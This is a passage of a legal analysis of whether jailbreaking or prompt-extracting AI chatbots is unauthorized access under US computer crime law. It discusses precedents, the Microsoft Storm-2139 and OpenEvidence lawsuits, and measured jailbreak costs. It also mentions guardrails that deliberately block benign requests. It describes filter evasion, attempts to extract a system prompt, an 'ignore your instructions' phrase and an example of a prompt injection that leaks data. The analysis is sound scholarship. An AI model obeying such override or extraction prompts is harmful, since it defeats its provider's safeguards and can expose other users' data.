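In several earlier prosecutions and lawsuits, people got something from a computer against its owner's wishes without stealing a password. Each resembles case A in some way, but none closely.

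In *United States v. Nosal* (2012), the Ninth Circuit considered the case of a man who left an executive search firm and then persuaded former colleagues to download names and contact details for him. The colleagues were allowed to use the database, but company policy forbade them to share its contents. The full court held that "exceeds authorized access" covers violations of limits on access to information, not limits on its use. It worried that the government's reading would make it a crime to lie about yourself on a dating site, and that websites could change what was criminal by rewriting their terms without notice.

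*Van Buren* later reached much the same result for the whole country, but the concern about notice still applies to guardrails. A provider can retrain its model overnight, so the model may refuse a question on Tuesday that it answered on Monday. If the guardrail determines what the customer is authorized to do, the provider has changed the reach of a criminal statute without telling anyone. The other side can fairly answer that a refusal gives better notice than a clause in unread terms, because the user sees it when she asks.

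In a second *Nosal* decision in 2016, the Ninth Circuit upheld Nosal's conviction for a later episode in which his associates used a current employee's password after the firm had revoked their own access. The two decisions fit the distinction between case A and case C.

In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a company used software to copy LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view, and LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit concluded at a preliminary stage that the copying was probably not access "without authorization," because no one needed permission to view the pages in the first place.

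*hiQ* does not apply directly to most chatbots, because they require an account. Henderson and Lemley note that OpenAI was offering a version of ChatGPT without a login in October 2024, and *hiQ* is closer to that case, since anyone could prompt the model. But LinkedIn was showing the profiles to the public, while a provider that trains its model to refuse a request is trying to withhold the answer from everyone. *hiQ* supports the claim that users may access the service, but leaves open whether every answer the model can give is also public.

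hiQ also lost in the end. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) recounts that the trial court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying pages and using fake profiles. The case ended with a judgment of $500,000 against hiQ and a permanent injunction. A user who wins the argument about hacking may still have broken a contract.

In *United States v. Auernheimer* (2014), AT&T's website filled in an iPad owner's email address whenever it received that iPad's identification number. Andrew Auernheimer's associate wrote a program that guessed the numbers and collected about 114,000 addresses. A jury convicted Auernheimer, but the Third Circuit overturned the verdict because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. In a footnote about New Jersey's computer crime law, the judges wrote that the program had collected information AT&T published by mistake, and that they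 saw no evidence it had got past a password or other code-based barrier.

The jailbreaker in case A has a better claim to sympathy because she takes nobody else's data. But the footnote was not part of the holding, and AT&T's server had no barrier. A provider that has trained its model to refuse can argue that it tried to withhold the answer and did not accidentally make it public.

The Nevada case *United States v. Kane* has the most similar facts. John Kane discovered that a sequence of button presses on a video poker machine made it pay an earlier win again at a higher stake. He and a friend, Andre Nestor, collected large sums this way, and prosecutors charged them with exceeding authorized access. The defense argued that the men had only pressed buttons that every player was allowed to press. After *Nosal*, the judge asked the prosecutors to justify the computer charge, and they withdrew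 it in 2013.

A jailbreaker can make the same defense, since she uses the controls the provider gave her, in an order it did not foresee. Kilovaty's side can answer that a charge prosecutors withdraw creates no precedent, and that Kane got no refusal from the poker machine, whereas a jailbreaker keeps trying after the chatbot refuses. But Kane's conduct was, if anything, closer to theft, because a casino loses money to such a bug, while the provider in case A loses only control over what its product writes.

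### Amazon v. Perplexity

A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit issued the most recent appellate decision on what access means, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), on August 4. The case concerns a shopping assistant that is an optional feature of Perplexity's web browser, Comet. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), Amazon also tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter. Perplexity declined to add a label to its web requests that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant.

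The outcome depended on how the product works. The browser runs on the user's computer and fetches Amazon's pages. The assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions such as where to go next. The user's browser carries them out, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

The panel took its definition of access from *Van Buren*. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) quotes it as "the act of entering a computer system itself or a particular part" of one, such as a file, folder or database. The judges found that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers directly, then considered whether it had used the assistant as a tool to do so. They concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, and that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves mean that Perplexity had "gained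 entry."

That emphasis on entry helps the jailbreaker. It matches the narrower of the two readings that Albert and colleagues describe, which requires a person to enter a closed area and not merely learn something from it. A lawyer defending case A in California could now argue that the Ninth Circuit treats access as entry and that her client never went beyond the prompt box.

The holding itself does not help her, however. It addresses who accesses a computer, and in case A that is clearly the customer, who signs in and types the prompt. The panel did not need to decide whether Perplexity's users had authorization, but authorization is the whole dispute about a jailbreak. The decision may even draw attention to users. Eric Goldman, a law professor, asks in his comments on McCarthy's analysis whether Amazon could sue the people who use the assistant if Perplexity is not responsible. In a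 footnote, the panel said only that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

The decision is more useful to people who help others jailbreak. On the panel's reasoning, someone who pastes a published jailbreak into a chatbot enters the provider's computers, but the person who published it does not. A company that sends jailbreaks to the provider from its own servers would be in a weaker position. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes that direct communication between servers, or an agent with more autonomy, could change the result. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling partly because people who only build tools for others often worry about the CFAA.

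The reasoning also strengthens the doubts about planted text. If a person accesses a website through her assistant, then a victim whose assistant obeys a malicious web page arguably accesses whatever the assistant opens next. She did not intend that access, and the attacker can argue that he did not access anything himself. A court that found this result absurd could treat the assistant as the attacker's tool.

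Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason as its federal claim. Wilson Sonsini reports that Amazon relied on § 502(c)(7), which concerns access to a computer. But the panel did not rule on § 502(c)(2), which is a provider's better argument in case A.

The ruling is also preliminary. The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, and wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the decision in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), so the case continues without the injunction.

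### The $5,000 loss

Even if a provider persuades a court that a jailbreak is unauthorized access, it will usually have to prove a loss of at least $5,000. The CFAA defines loss as any reasonable cost to a victim. This includes the cost of responding to the offense, assessing the damage and restoring data or systems to their earlier condition, as well as revenue lost and costs incurred because service was interrupted. Albert and colleagues add that the Supreme Court in *Van Buren* tied loss to "technological harms," the kind of injury that hacking causes to computers and data.

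An ordinary jailbreak may cause no technological harm. The provider's servers do about the same work for a jailbreak as for any other prompt of that length, and a paying customer has paid for that work. No files need restoring, and no other customer loses service. The provider worries about the content of the answer, which may embarrass the company or help someone commit a crime. Those concerns are serious, but they are not technological harms.

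The provider's best response is to count its employees' time toward the loss threshold, as Facebook did in *Power Ventures*. The threshold is low for a technology company. Four engineers who each spend 20 hours on an incident, at $75 an hour, cost $6,000. A sophisticated attack that forces a provider to search its logs and find out what leaked could easily reach the threshold.

The cost of improving the guardrail is harder to count. A jailbreak does not alter the guardrail, so a provider that retrains its model is improving its defense rather than repairing damage. Providers also do this work continually, in response to many users, and would struggle to show how much of it one customer caused. They cannot simply attribute the combined cost of responding to thousands of unrelated jailbreakers to one of them.

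State-law claims face a similar obstacle. A provider might sue for trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's movable property, which can include a computer. Henderson and Lemley point to *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), in which the California Supreme Court rejected such a claim over unwanted emails to Intel's employees because the emails had distracted the employees but had not harmed Intel's computers. A provider would have much the same problem if it objected to what its model wrote rather than to damage to its computers.

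None of this limits prosecutors, who can charge the basic (a)(2) offense, a misdemeanor, without proving any loss. The $5,000 rule therefore protects a jailbreaker more from a lawsuit by the company than from prosecution.

### Lenity and free speech

Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Because the CFAA's words mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases, the rule also helps defendants in private lawsuits. The panel in *Amazon v. Perplexity* applied the rule in such a suit. Ropes & Gray quote the judges' concern that Amazon's theory required a "novel interpretation far afield" from the purpose of preventing hacking and could expose ordinary users to prosecution.

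A jailbreaker can make the same argument with some force. If careful lawyers can read *Van Buren* either to require entry into a closed area or to forbid obtaining anything off limits, she could not have known which reading a court would choose. The panel's concern about ordinary users also applies, since people often rephrase a question after a refusal without thinking of it as an attack.

But lenity applies only when a statute is truly ambiguous, and a statute does not become ambiguous just because the technology is new. A prosecutor could argue that *Van Buren* supplied a clear test and that the only dispute is whether a particular guardrail closes off part of a particular system, which is a factual question that lenity does not settle. This argument is more convincing for a filter in front of a stored system prompt than for a model trained to avoid discussing a subject.

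The free-speech argument starts from the fact that a jailbreak is usually English prose. Albert and colleagues think a court would apply at least intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that a restriction serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. They doubt that a damage charge under (a)(5)(A) based on a sentence like "Ignore your instructions" would pass that test. A court might avoid the constitutional question by reading the statute more narrowly.

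The closest precedent they found is *MBTA v. Anderson*. In 2008, Boston's transit authority tried to stop MIT students from giving a conference talk about how to ride the subway for free. It argued that the talk would transmit "information" that could damage its computers. At a hearing, the judge suggested that "information" has a more technical meaning in the statute, where it appears beside "program," "code" and "command." The case then settled, so there is no written opinion to rely on.

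*Anderson* fits the person who publishes a jailbreak better than the one who uses it, because the students were speaking to an audience, while a user who prompts a model is operating a machine. Albert and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Courts have allowed more regulation of what computer code does than of what it expresses, and a judge could likewise treat a prompt as functional. An SQL injection is also text, but its author would have little chance of succeeding with a First Amendment defense. The constitutional argument is therefore stronger as a reason to read the statute narrowly than as a complete defense for case A.

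### Harm that other laws already cover

Much of what people fear from jailbreaks is illegal whether or not a jailbreak is hacking. Fraud is illegal, and the CFAA's damage provision covers releasing malicious code that damages computers. Henderson and Lemley mention criminal cases over AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They also describe a 2024 lawsuit by the San Francisco City Attorney against the owners of websites that used altered open models to make intimate images without consent. They would rather have statutes distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones than leave that to companies' terms.

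This approach punishes people for what they do, not for how they phrase a prompt. Someone who gets a weapon recipe from a model without guardrails is as dangerous as someone who jailbreaks a model to get it, but a rule against jailbreaking would apply only to the second person.

Prosecutors can act as soon as a user has child sexual abuse imagery, because possessing it is a crime. But a person who obtains malicious code and keeps it has usually not yet committed a computer crime. In his Lawfare essay, Kilovaty stresses that the consequences could be dire once someone runs such code. Treating the jailbreak as a crime would let prosecutors step in before anyone is hurt, but it would also reach the many people who never meant to run the code.

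Those other laws also do little for the provider, which is seldom the direct victim. Its natural claim is for breach of contract, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that too. When they wrote in 2024, model makers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or an injunction to enforce its terms. A provider that disclaims ownership of its model's answers would have trouble proving its losses from a forbidden answer. Federal copyright law may also block some contract claims meant to control copying, although Henderson and Lemley think rules against harmful use are more likely to survive than rules against competition.

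Proponents of this view accept that it leaves companies with fewer ways to prevent misuse. A provider can still ban a customer it catches misusing the service, without suing anyone, and if she comes back, it has the much stronger CFAA claim described in case B.

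## What companies have claimed in court when guardrails were bypassed

Microsoft and OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot company, have each sued people for getting past the guardrails on their AI products, alleging hacking. But each also accused the defendants of using someone else's credentials to get in, which makes the lawsuits weaker tests of case A.

### Microsoft and Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people, a group it calls Storm-2139, in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed the following February, names four of the defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

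The dispute concerns the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft rents OpenAI's models to businesses, including DALL-E, which makes images from written descriptions. A customer's software must identify itself with a login token or an access key. In late July 2024, Microsoft found that customers' keys were being used to make prohibited images. It does not know exactly how the group responsible got all of them, but Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* attributes the thefts to credentials that members found exposed in public sources.

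Microsoft describes two pieces of custom software. The first, a program called de3u, let people who could not write code request images through a simple screen. The second, a reverse proxy, was a server that relayed their requests to Microsoft and saved the finished images on a rented computer in Virginia. The requests carried stolen keys and imitated those of real customers. The system could also remove the hidden label that identifies an image as made by the service. According to Microsoft, the group sold access to others, and the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

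Producing those images also required getting past guardrails. The service scores prompts and outputs for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and blocks what its settings prohibit. By default, it also rewrites image prompts to make them safer. De3u tried to stop the rewriting and told the user when the service had rejected a prompt. Microsoft alleges that these features helped the defendants work out how to get past its filters. This part of the scheme was a jailbreak, which an account holder could have carried out in much the same way with her own key.

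### Which claims depend on the stolen keys

Microsoft makes seven claims. Most would fail against defendants who had used their own accounts.

| Claim | Main facts behind it | If the defendants had used their own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA, § 1030(a)(5)(C) | Entry with other customers' keys | Fails, because this offense requires access "without authorization" |
| Section 1201, circumvention | Stolen keys, plus one sentence about evading filters | Survives only if a filter controls access to a copyrighted work |
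| Section 1201, trafficking | Supplying the software and the proxy service | Survives only on the same condition |
| Lanham Act (trademarks) | Microsoft's name in the images' hidden labels | Could survive |
| RICO (organized crime) | Wire fraud and access device fraud, both committed with the keys | Fails |
| Trespass to chattels | Unauthorized use of Microsoft's computers | Probably fails, because the defendants had permission to use them |
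| Interference with contracts | Spending money in customers' accounts | Fails |

In its hacking claim, Microsoft alleges that its computers are not open to everyone, that users must authenticate themselves, and that the defendants did so with other people's keys. It does not mention filters in that claim. It also avoids § 1030(a)(2), so it does not have to argue that a forbidden image is information from an off-limits part of a computer. To meet the $5,000 threshold, it relies on months of work by its staff and outside lawyers, and on the value of the services taken.

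The jailbreak matters little to Microsoft's hacking claim. Microsoft concedes that three of the defendants do not appear to have made anything that broke its rules, yet it accuses them of hacking along with the rest. On its theory, they violated the CFAA by using someone else's key to get access, regardless of what they then asked for.

Microsoft's circumvention claim under Section 1201 is its only claim that relies directly on filter evasion. Its main argument there is that keys control access to its copyrighted software. It also argues that the defendants got around the filters and reached "portions of Microsoft's Azure software that would have otherwise been denied." This resembles Kilovaty's argument that a jailbreaker reaches closed portions of the AI, and it has the same weakness. Someone who evades an image filter receives a picture, and Microsoft does not identify any program that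 the filter had kept closed to that person. Whether a filter is the kind of access control that Section 1201 protects is a question of copyright law. Microsoft seeks between $200 and $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts, or $500,000 to $6.25 million on this claim alone.

Microsoft could have made a better argument from its own description of the service. Customers can adjust some filter settings, but only those Microsoft has approved have full control. Unfiltered output is therefore partly a privilege that Microsoft grants to particular accounts, as a company might give only some employees access to a folder. A provider could argue that a customer who evades the filter has taken a privilege reserved for others, which would make the filter more like the gates in *Van Buren*.

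The trademark claim does not depend on the keys. The service puts a hidden label containing Microsoft's trademark in each image, and Microsoft argues that people may think it approved of the content. A customer who jailbroke the service from her own account and shared the results would spread the same label. But the claim is awkward because Microsoft's own system attached the label, which correctly identifies the service that made the image. It is also based on generating or distributing labeled images, whether or not the person bypassed a guardrail.

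Microsoft does not sue for breach of contract, although it quotes at length from its customer agreement, which forbids customers to "work around any technical limitations" in its products. This is presumably because the defendants were using other people's accounts and had no agreement of their own for those accounts. Breach of contract would be the obvious claim against the jailbreaker in case A, although Microsoft would still face the difficulty Henderson and Lemley describe in proving losses.

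### What the court decided

The court granted Microsoft a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which allowed it to seize a website the group relied on. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) dates the news of the seizure to January 10, 2025, when the filings became public. To grant a preliminary injunction, a judge has to think the plaintiff is likely to win on at least one claim. Microsoft had a good claim based on the stolen keys, so the court didn't need to rule on the filters.

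There is little record of what happened later in the case. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's operations through June 2026, says the case resulted in a court order to seize domains but mentions no final judgment.

Even a final judgment might not settle whether jailbreaking counts as unauthorized access. Defendants who live abroad and hide their identities often never appear, and a court can then enter a default judgment, treating the facts in the complaint as admitted. In *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-8*, an earlier case brought by Microsoft and a financial industry group, the defendants filed no opposition and the court entered a default judgment. A judge should still check that the alleged facts amount to a violation, but no one is there to argue otherwise. In the Storm-2139 case, a default judgment could rest entirely on the keys, without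 clarifying the law on jailbreaks.

A prosecution would test the theory more seriously, since a defendant facing prison has strong reason to contest it. In February 2025, Microsoft announced that it was preparing to refer members of the group to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. It had already dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complications if a criminal case ran alongside the civil one, but it kept the right to bring them again. Microsoft's list includes no charge or arrest related to Storm-2139, although it includes arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt after two other Microsoft operations.

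If prosecutors brought charges, they would have little reason to mention jailbreaking. They could charge an outsider who used stolen keys with ordinary hacking and wire fraud, and the Justice Department's charging policy would allow it. Arguing that evading a filter was also a crime would give the defense something to dispute without adding much to the case.

### OpenEvidence and the hidden instructions

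OpenEvidence's lawsuit against Pathway Medical comes closer to the disputed question because the prompts themselves are central to the case. OpenEvidence runs a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from medical research, and Pathway offers a similar product. The *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets*, filed in February 2025, accuses Pathway and its co-founder and chief medical officer, Louis Mullie, of trying to extract OpenEvidence's system prompt.

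Members of the public can ask OpenEvidence's chatbot two questions a week for free. Health professionals get unlimited free access to a more powerful model, but must register with a National Provider Identifier, a number the federal government assigns to American health care providers. OpenEvidence alleges that in September 2024 Mullie registered with the number of a real medical professional in Florida.

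On November 9, according to the complaint, he sent dozens of prompts designed to reveal the chatbot's instructions. Some began with an ordinary question about a drug and then asked for the system prompt. Others disguised the request in medical language, such as by asking what to prescribe to an AI so that it would answer the way OpenEvidence does. OpenEvidence had trained the model to refuse such requests, and its terms of use prohibited attempts to get around its protective measures.

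The company sued under the CFAA, Section 1201, trade secret law, contract law and a Massachusetts statute on unfair competition. In its hacking claim, it argued that all of Mullie's access was unauthorized because he entered under a false identity. It also argued that the prompts themselves were a way around its protections, intended to trick the chatbot into disclosing what it was designed to keep secret. Unlike the first argument, this one depends on treating a jailbreak as hacking.

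A system prompt fits that theory better than a newly written answer does, because it is stored text. But OpenEvidence may have lost nothing. Its complaint quotes the prompts entered into the chatbot but not the replies, and it alleges only "on information and belief" that Pathway obtained some or all of the system prompt. Lawyers use that phrase for things their client suspects but cannot yet show. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Pathway Medical says the chatbot kept answering that the question was outside its scope, which would mean the guardrail worked.

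### Pathway's defense

The first of Pathway's three arguments against the hacking claim was that the CFAA does not apply to a website anyone can use without logging in. It relied on *hiQ*, the Ninth Circuit's decision on copying public LinkedIn profiles. Mullie could have typed the same prompts as an ordinary visitor, so in Pathway's view there was no barrier to access.

This argument is plausible because OpenEvidence has a free public version, but it does not fully answer the complaint. A visitor gets two questions a week, so even two dozen prompts would have taken twelve weeks. Visitors also use a different model, trained on less data. If Mullie used a false number to get unlimited access to the better model, he got something closed to the public. A court in Massachusetts also does not have to follow *hiQ*, which is a Ninth Circuit decision.

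It is harder to say whether the number worked like a stolen password. A stolen password opens someone else's account, but Mullie created a new one, and Pathway maintains that he used his own name and email address. He is a licensed doctor in Canada, so he belonged to the profession the service was meant for but had no American identifier to enter. Provider numbers are also listed in a public federal registry. On these facts, entering the number looks more like making a false statement on a registration form than using a stolen password, though OpenEvidence can reply that it made the number a condition of entry and that Mullie knew it was not his.

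Pathway next argued that it had not obtained any information, which § 1030(a)(2) requires. This is convincing for the system prompt if the chatbot refused every time. It is weaker for the first part of OpenEvidence's claim, because if the whole account was unauthorized, even a correct answer about a drug's side effects would count as information obtained through it. The CFAA also punishes attempts, in § 1030(b), but OpenEvidence did not rely on that provision.

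Finally, Pathway disputed the harm. OpenEvidence alleged that it had spent well over $5,000 investigating and blocking accounts linked to Pathway. Pathway replied that blocking a competitor that has damaged nothing is not the kind of technological harm the Supreme Court described in *Van Buren*. Pathway has a good point about the damage offense that OpenEvidence also invoked, § 1030(a)(5)(A), because a refused prompt leaves the system unchanged. On loss, *Power Ventures* helps OpenEvidence because Facebook's award in that case included the cost of blocking Power.

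OpenEvidence sent Pathway a cease-and-desist letter on December 19, 2024, and alleges that Pathway accessed the service again afterwards, while OpenEvidence's engineers were still installing the blocks. It could also draw on *Power Ventures* for this later access. But elsewhere in the complaint, OpenEvidence dates the most recent attempt to December 19. If the letter and the attempt came on the same day, Pathway could argue that whoever logged in had not yet seen the letter. OpenEvidence also gives no details of what that person asked.

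The trade secret claim requires OpenEvidence to show that its system prompt was valuable because it was secret, that the company took reasonable steps to protect it, and that Pathway acquired, disclosed or used it through improper means. A court could find a trick improper without deciding whether it was unauthorized access to a computer. But Pathway pointed out that a failed attempt is not an acquisition, and that OpenEvidence had never described what was in the prompt. Some providers, including Anthropic, publish their system prompts. The claim also wouldn't help a provider whose customer had extracted a weapon recipe, because the recipe is not the provider's secret.

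OpenEvidence voluntarily dropped the suit before the court ruled on Pathway's motion. A ruling might have decided whether manipulative prompts can violate the CFAA before anyone proved what Mullie did, because a judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would break the law. OpenEvidence brought two similar suits in 2025, against Veracity and against Doximity, an online network for doctors. It settled with Veracity, but companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial, so the settlement is not evidence that the hacking theory was right or wrong.

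### How the lawsuits compare with the four cases

The Storm-2139 lawsuit is mainly case C, because every end user got in with another customer's key. Some also jailbroke the service, as in case A, but Microsoft did not need that fact for its hacking claim. Microsoft describes a much milder process for its real customers. When it confirms that an account is being used abusively, it emails the customer and usually allows a chance to explain or fix the problem. It may suspend or close the account if the abuse continues or is severe.

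The Pathway lawsuit combines case A, because Mullie's prompts were a jailbreak attempt, with a disputed form of case C, because the identifier belonged to someone else. The alleged return after the letter is close to case B, and would be a stronger example if OpenEvidence had shown that Pathway read the letter and then opened a new account.

Neither lawsuit involves case D, although OpenEvidence uses a version of it to explain why prompt injection is dangerous. In its example, a user tells a shop's order-lookup chatbot to ignore its instructions and hand over another customer's account data. But OpenEvidence does not allege that Mullie sought anyone else's records, so the example makes his conduct sound more like a conventional break-in than the facts in the complaint do.

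The dispute would have been a cleaner test of case A if Mullie had never registered on OpenEvidence's website and had used his two free questions that week to ask for the system prompt. With no false identity or ignored letter to cite, OpenEvidence would have had to argue that the wording of a question can by itself be unauthorized access.

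## How strong a barrier must be before the law protects it

Lawyers on both sides of case A agree that someone who gets past a password has broken in, and few now argue that violating the terms of use counts as breaking in. They disagree about guardrails, which block some requests but can miss the same requests worded differently. Kerr's article on computer trespass offers a detailed theory of which obstacles should count.

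### Kerr's speed bumps and real barriers

Kerr begins with physical trespass. New York punishes a person who enters premises "unlawfully," which it defines as entering without license or privilege, but the statute does not specify when anyone has a license or privilege. People mostly know from shared understandings, which Kerr calls trespass norms. During opening hours, a customer may walk into a flower shop through an unlocked door, though not into a back room marked for employees. People may not walk into a private house just because the door is unlocked. These norms depend on the kind of space, the way a person gets in, and the context, such as whether the owner gave him a key.

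Many of these norms are still unsettled online. Kerr therefore wants judges to choose the rule that would work best, and he expects their decisions to shape later norms. Under his proposed rule, access is unauthorized when a computer's owner requires authentication and the person who gets in is neither the authenticated user nor that user's agent.

Kerr treats lesser obstacles as speed bumps, which slow people down without making it a trespass to continue. His examples include unpublished web addresses, terms of use, IP blocks, and newspaper paywalls that readers can reset by clearing their browser's cookies. He finds a closer case in the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that requires visitors to type distorted words to prove they are human. It resembles a password gate, but the website shows everyone the password, so Kerr concludes that using a program to solve the puzzle is not a trespass.

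Refusal training is a speed bump under this theory because it does not verify who is asking, and any customer who finds the right wording gets the answer. Kerr also says that an owner who grants someone an account authorizes her to use it "for any reason," which covers the customer in case A.

A separate filter can be much harder to get past, but Kerr's test depends on what a barrier checks, not how hard it is to pass. A filter checks the content of a message and, like a CAPTCHA, lets through anyone who submits the right kind of text.

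An identity check is a strong enough barrier for the law to protect. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026), OpenAI's specialized security model completed 95 percent of a set of requests, while the standard model with its guardrails on completed 1.5 percent. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that OpenAI gives only vetted users access to the specialized model. Someone who borrows a vetted researcher's login has bypassed authentication, but someone who jailbreaks the standard model to get the same answers has not, because the login protects a particular model rather than the answers it might give.

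For Kerr, a ban's effect depends on whether a reasonable person would take it to mean "don't do that" or "go away and never come back." The user may open a new account and use it properly only if the ban has the first meaning. He thinks repeated bans eventually take on the second. The wording of the ban therefore matters in case B, as it does under *Power Ventures*. Kerr is less clear about what happens if a user who was told only "don't do that" opens another account and does it again.

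Kerr developed the theory for websites, which are open to everyone by default. Those who side with Kilovaty could accept Kerr's account of norms but reject the authentication rule. If most people came to see defeating a bioweapons filter as a break-in, a court could adopt that norm in place of that rule. But even providers do not yet agree on what counts as an intrusion. OpenEvidence sued over an attempt to extract its system prompt, while Anthropic says it does not intend to prevent techniques that make Claude reveal its own.

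Kerr also admits that it is sometimes unclear what counts as authentication. A hard-to-guess web address and the cookie that keeps someone logged in are both long strings of characters, and the cookie counts as a password only because people understand it that way. His other example is an imagined website that demands a secret password but announces that it is either "red" or "green." Guardrails raise this problem more often, since many stop a careless user but not a persistent one.

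### Three possible rules

A court could protect any technical barrier, as Kilovaty's reasoning implies, or only authentication, as Kerr's does. A compromise would be to protect only barriers of reasonable strength, which would cover a well-built filter without criminalizing everyone who rephrases a question.

| | Any barrier counts | Only a reasonably strong barrier counts | Only authentication counts |
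|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: jailbreak by an account holder | Violation | Depends on the model, the subject and the date | No violation |
| Case B: return after a ban | Violation | Doubtful if a new email address is enough to get back in | Violation if the ban clearly excluded the person |
| Case C: stolen access key | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Case D: another customer's records | Violation | Depends on how the company protected the records | Violation if the records are behind that customer's login |

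The first rule is simple, and it lets providers protect a new kind of system without waiting for courts to approve each defense. Its main problem is that providers deliberately block some harmless requests. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around the security filters of its Claude Fable 5 model, larger than for earlier models, which stops some benign prompts so that fewer dangerous ones get through. OpenAI warns in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks that seem unrelated to security. Under the first rule, a programmer who rewords a blocked request to repair her own code has bypassed a legally protected barrier, even if the provider would agree that the request should have been allowed.

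OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an option to retry a prompt on a less capable model, which is meant to reduce the inconvenience of stricter safeguards. A user who sees that option could reasonably think the provider objects to the more capable model answering her prompt rather than to her asking it.

Under the second rule, a successful jailbreak doesn't by itself prove that the guardrail was weak, though the jailbreaker could argue that it does. Burglars sometimes defeat good locks. A court would have to look at how much effort the bypass took, or would normally take.

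The second rule also produces an odd result in case D. The company keeps customers' records apart with a system prompt, which is a weak barrier, so someone who tricks its agent might escape liability even though the customer whose records leak had no say in that design. Asking whose login protects the records avoids this problem, because the attacker reached them without that customer's credentials. But if the company never required a login, the case begins to resemble *Auernheimer*, in which AT&T had left email addresses where anyone could retrieve them.

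In case B, a strength requirement conflicts with *Power Ventures*, where the ruling depended on Facebook's letter and not on how hard its IP block was to avoid. A judge could keep that result by treating an individual ban as a separate way to withdraw permission.

### What testers have measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading AI models, partly by attacking their guardrails. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says AISI has found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests, for every system whose safeguards it has tested. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of similarly capable models without guardrails.

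The effort needed to jailbreak a model can differ greatly between systems. UK AISI tested two systems, released six months apart, with requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

Subject matter makes a similar difference. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the institute's work, gives figures of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. UK AISI found such a gap within a single model, and found that some models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, general capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. UK AISI attributes strong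 guardrails mostly to the work a company puts into them.

Testers have continued to find universal jailbreaks in 2026. UK AISI found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* says that finding it took six hours of expert work and that a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying OpenAI's fix. In February, UK AISI had announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Expert hours are a less reliable measure of a barrier's strength when a computer can do part of the searching.

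FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the strength of a model's safeguards by how much it costs to jailbreak the model. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers ran the same attacks against four models and estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. They found one that worked in every domain for Grok 4.5 at $58, and they also jailbroke Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their method would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume a low-effort attacker, and expertise increased the number of successful jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

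*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested 7,826 harmful requests and used three other models to check each apparent success. Both Anthropic models resisted most attacks, and the attacks that succeeded were mainly those that adapted over repeated attempts.

Guardrails can change quickly. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI reported that in its own tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of requests and its successor, Astra, refused 91.5 percent. OpenAI had published the system card for GPT-5.6 less than two months earlier.

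### Why these numbers do not supply a legal threshold

Suppose a court decided that a guardrail counts as a barrier if an expert needs at least an hour to defeat it. Of the two systems in UK AISI's comparison, only the second would qualify. A single model's guardrails could also meet the test for biology but not for fraud, so the same user could commit a crime with one prompt but not with the next. That might be defensible, because the provider focused its effort on the greater danger, but users couldn't be expected to know which guardrails would take an expert an hour to defeat.

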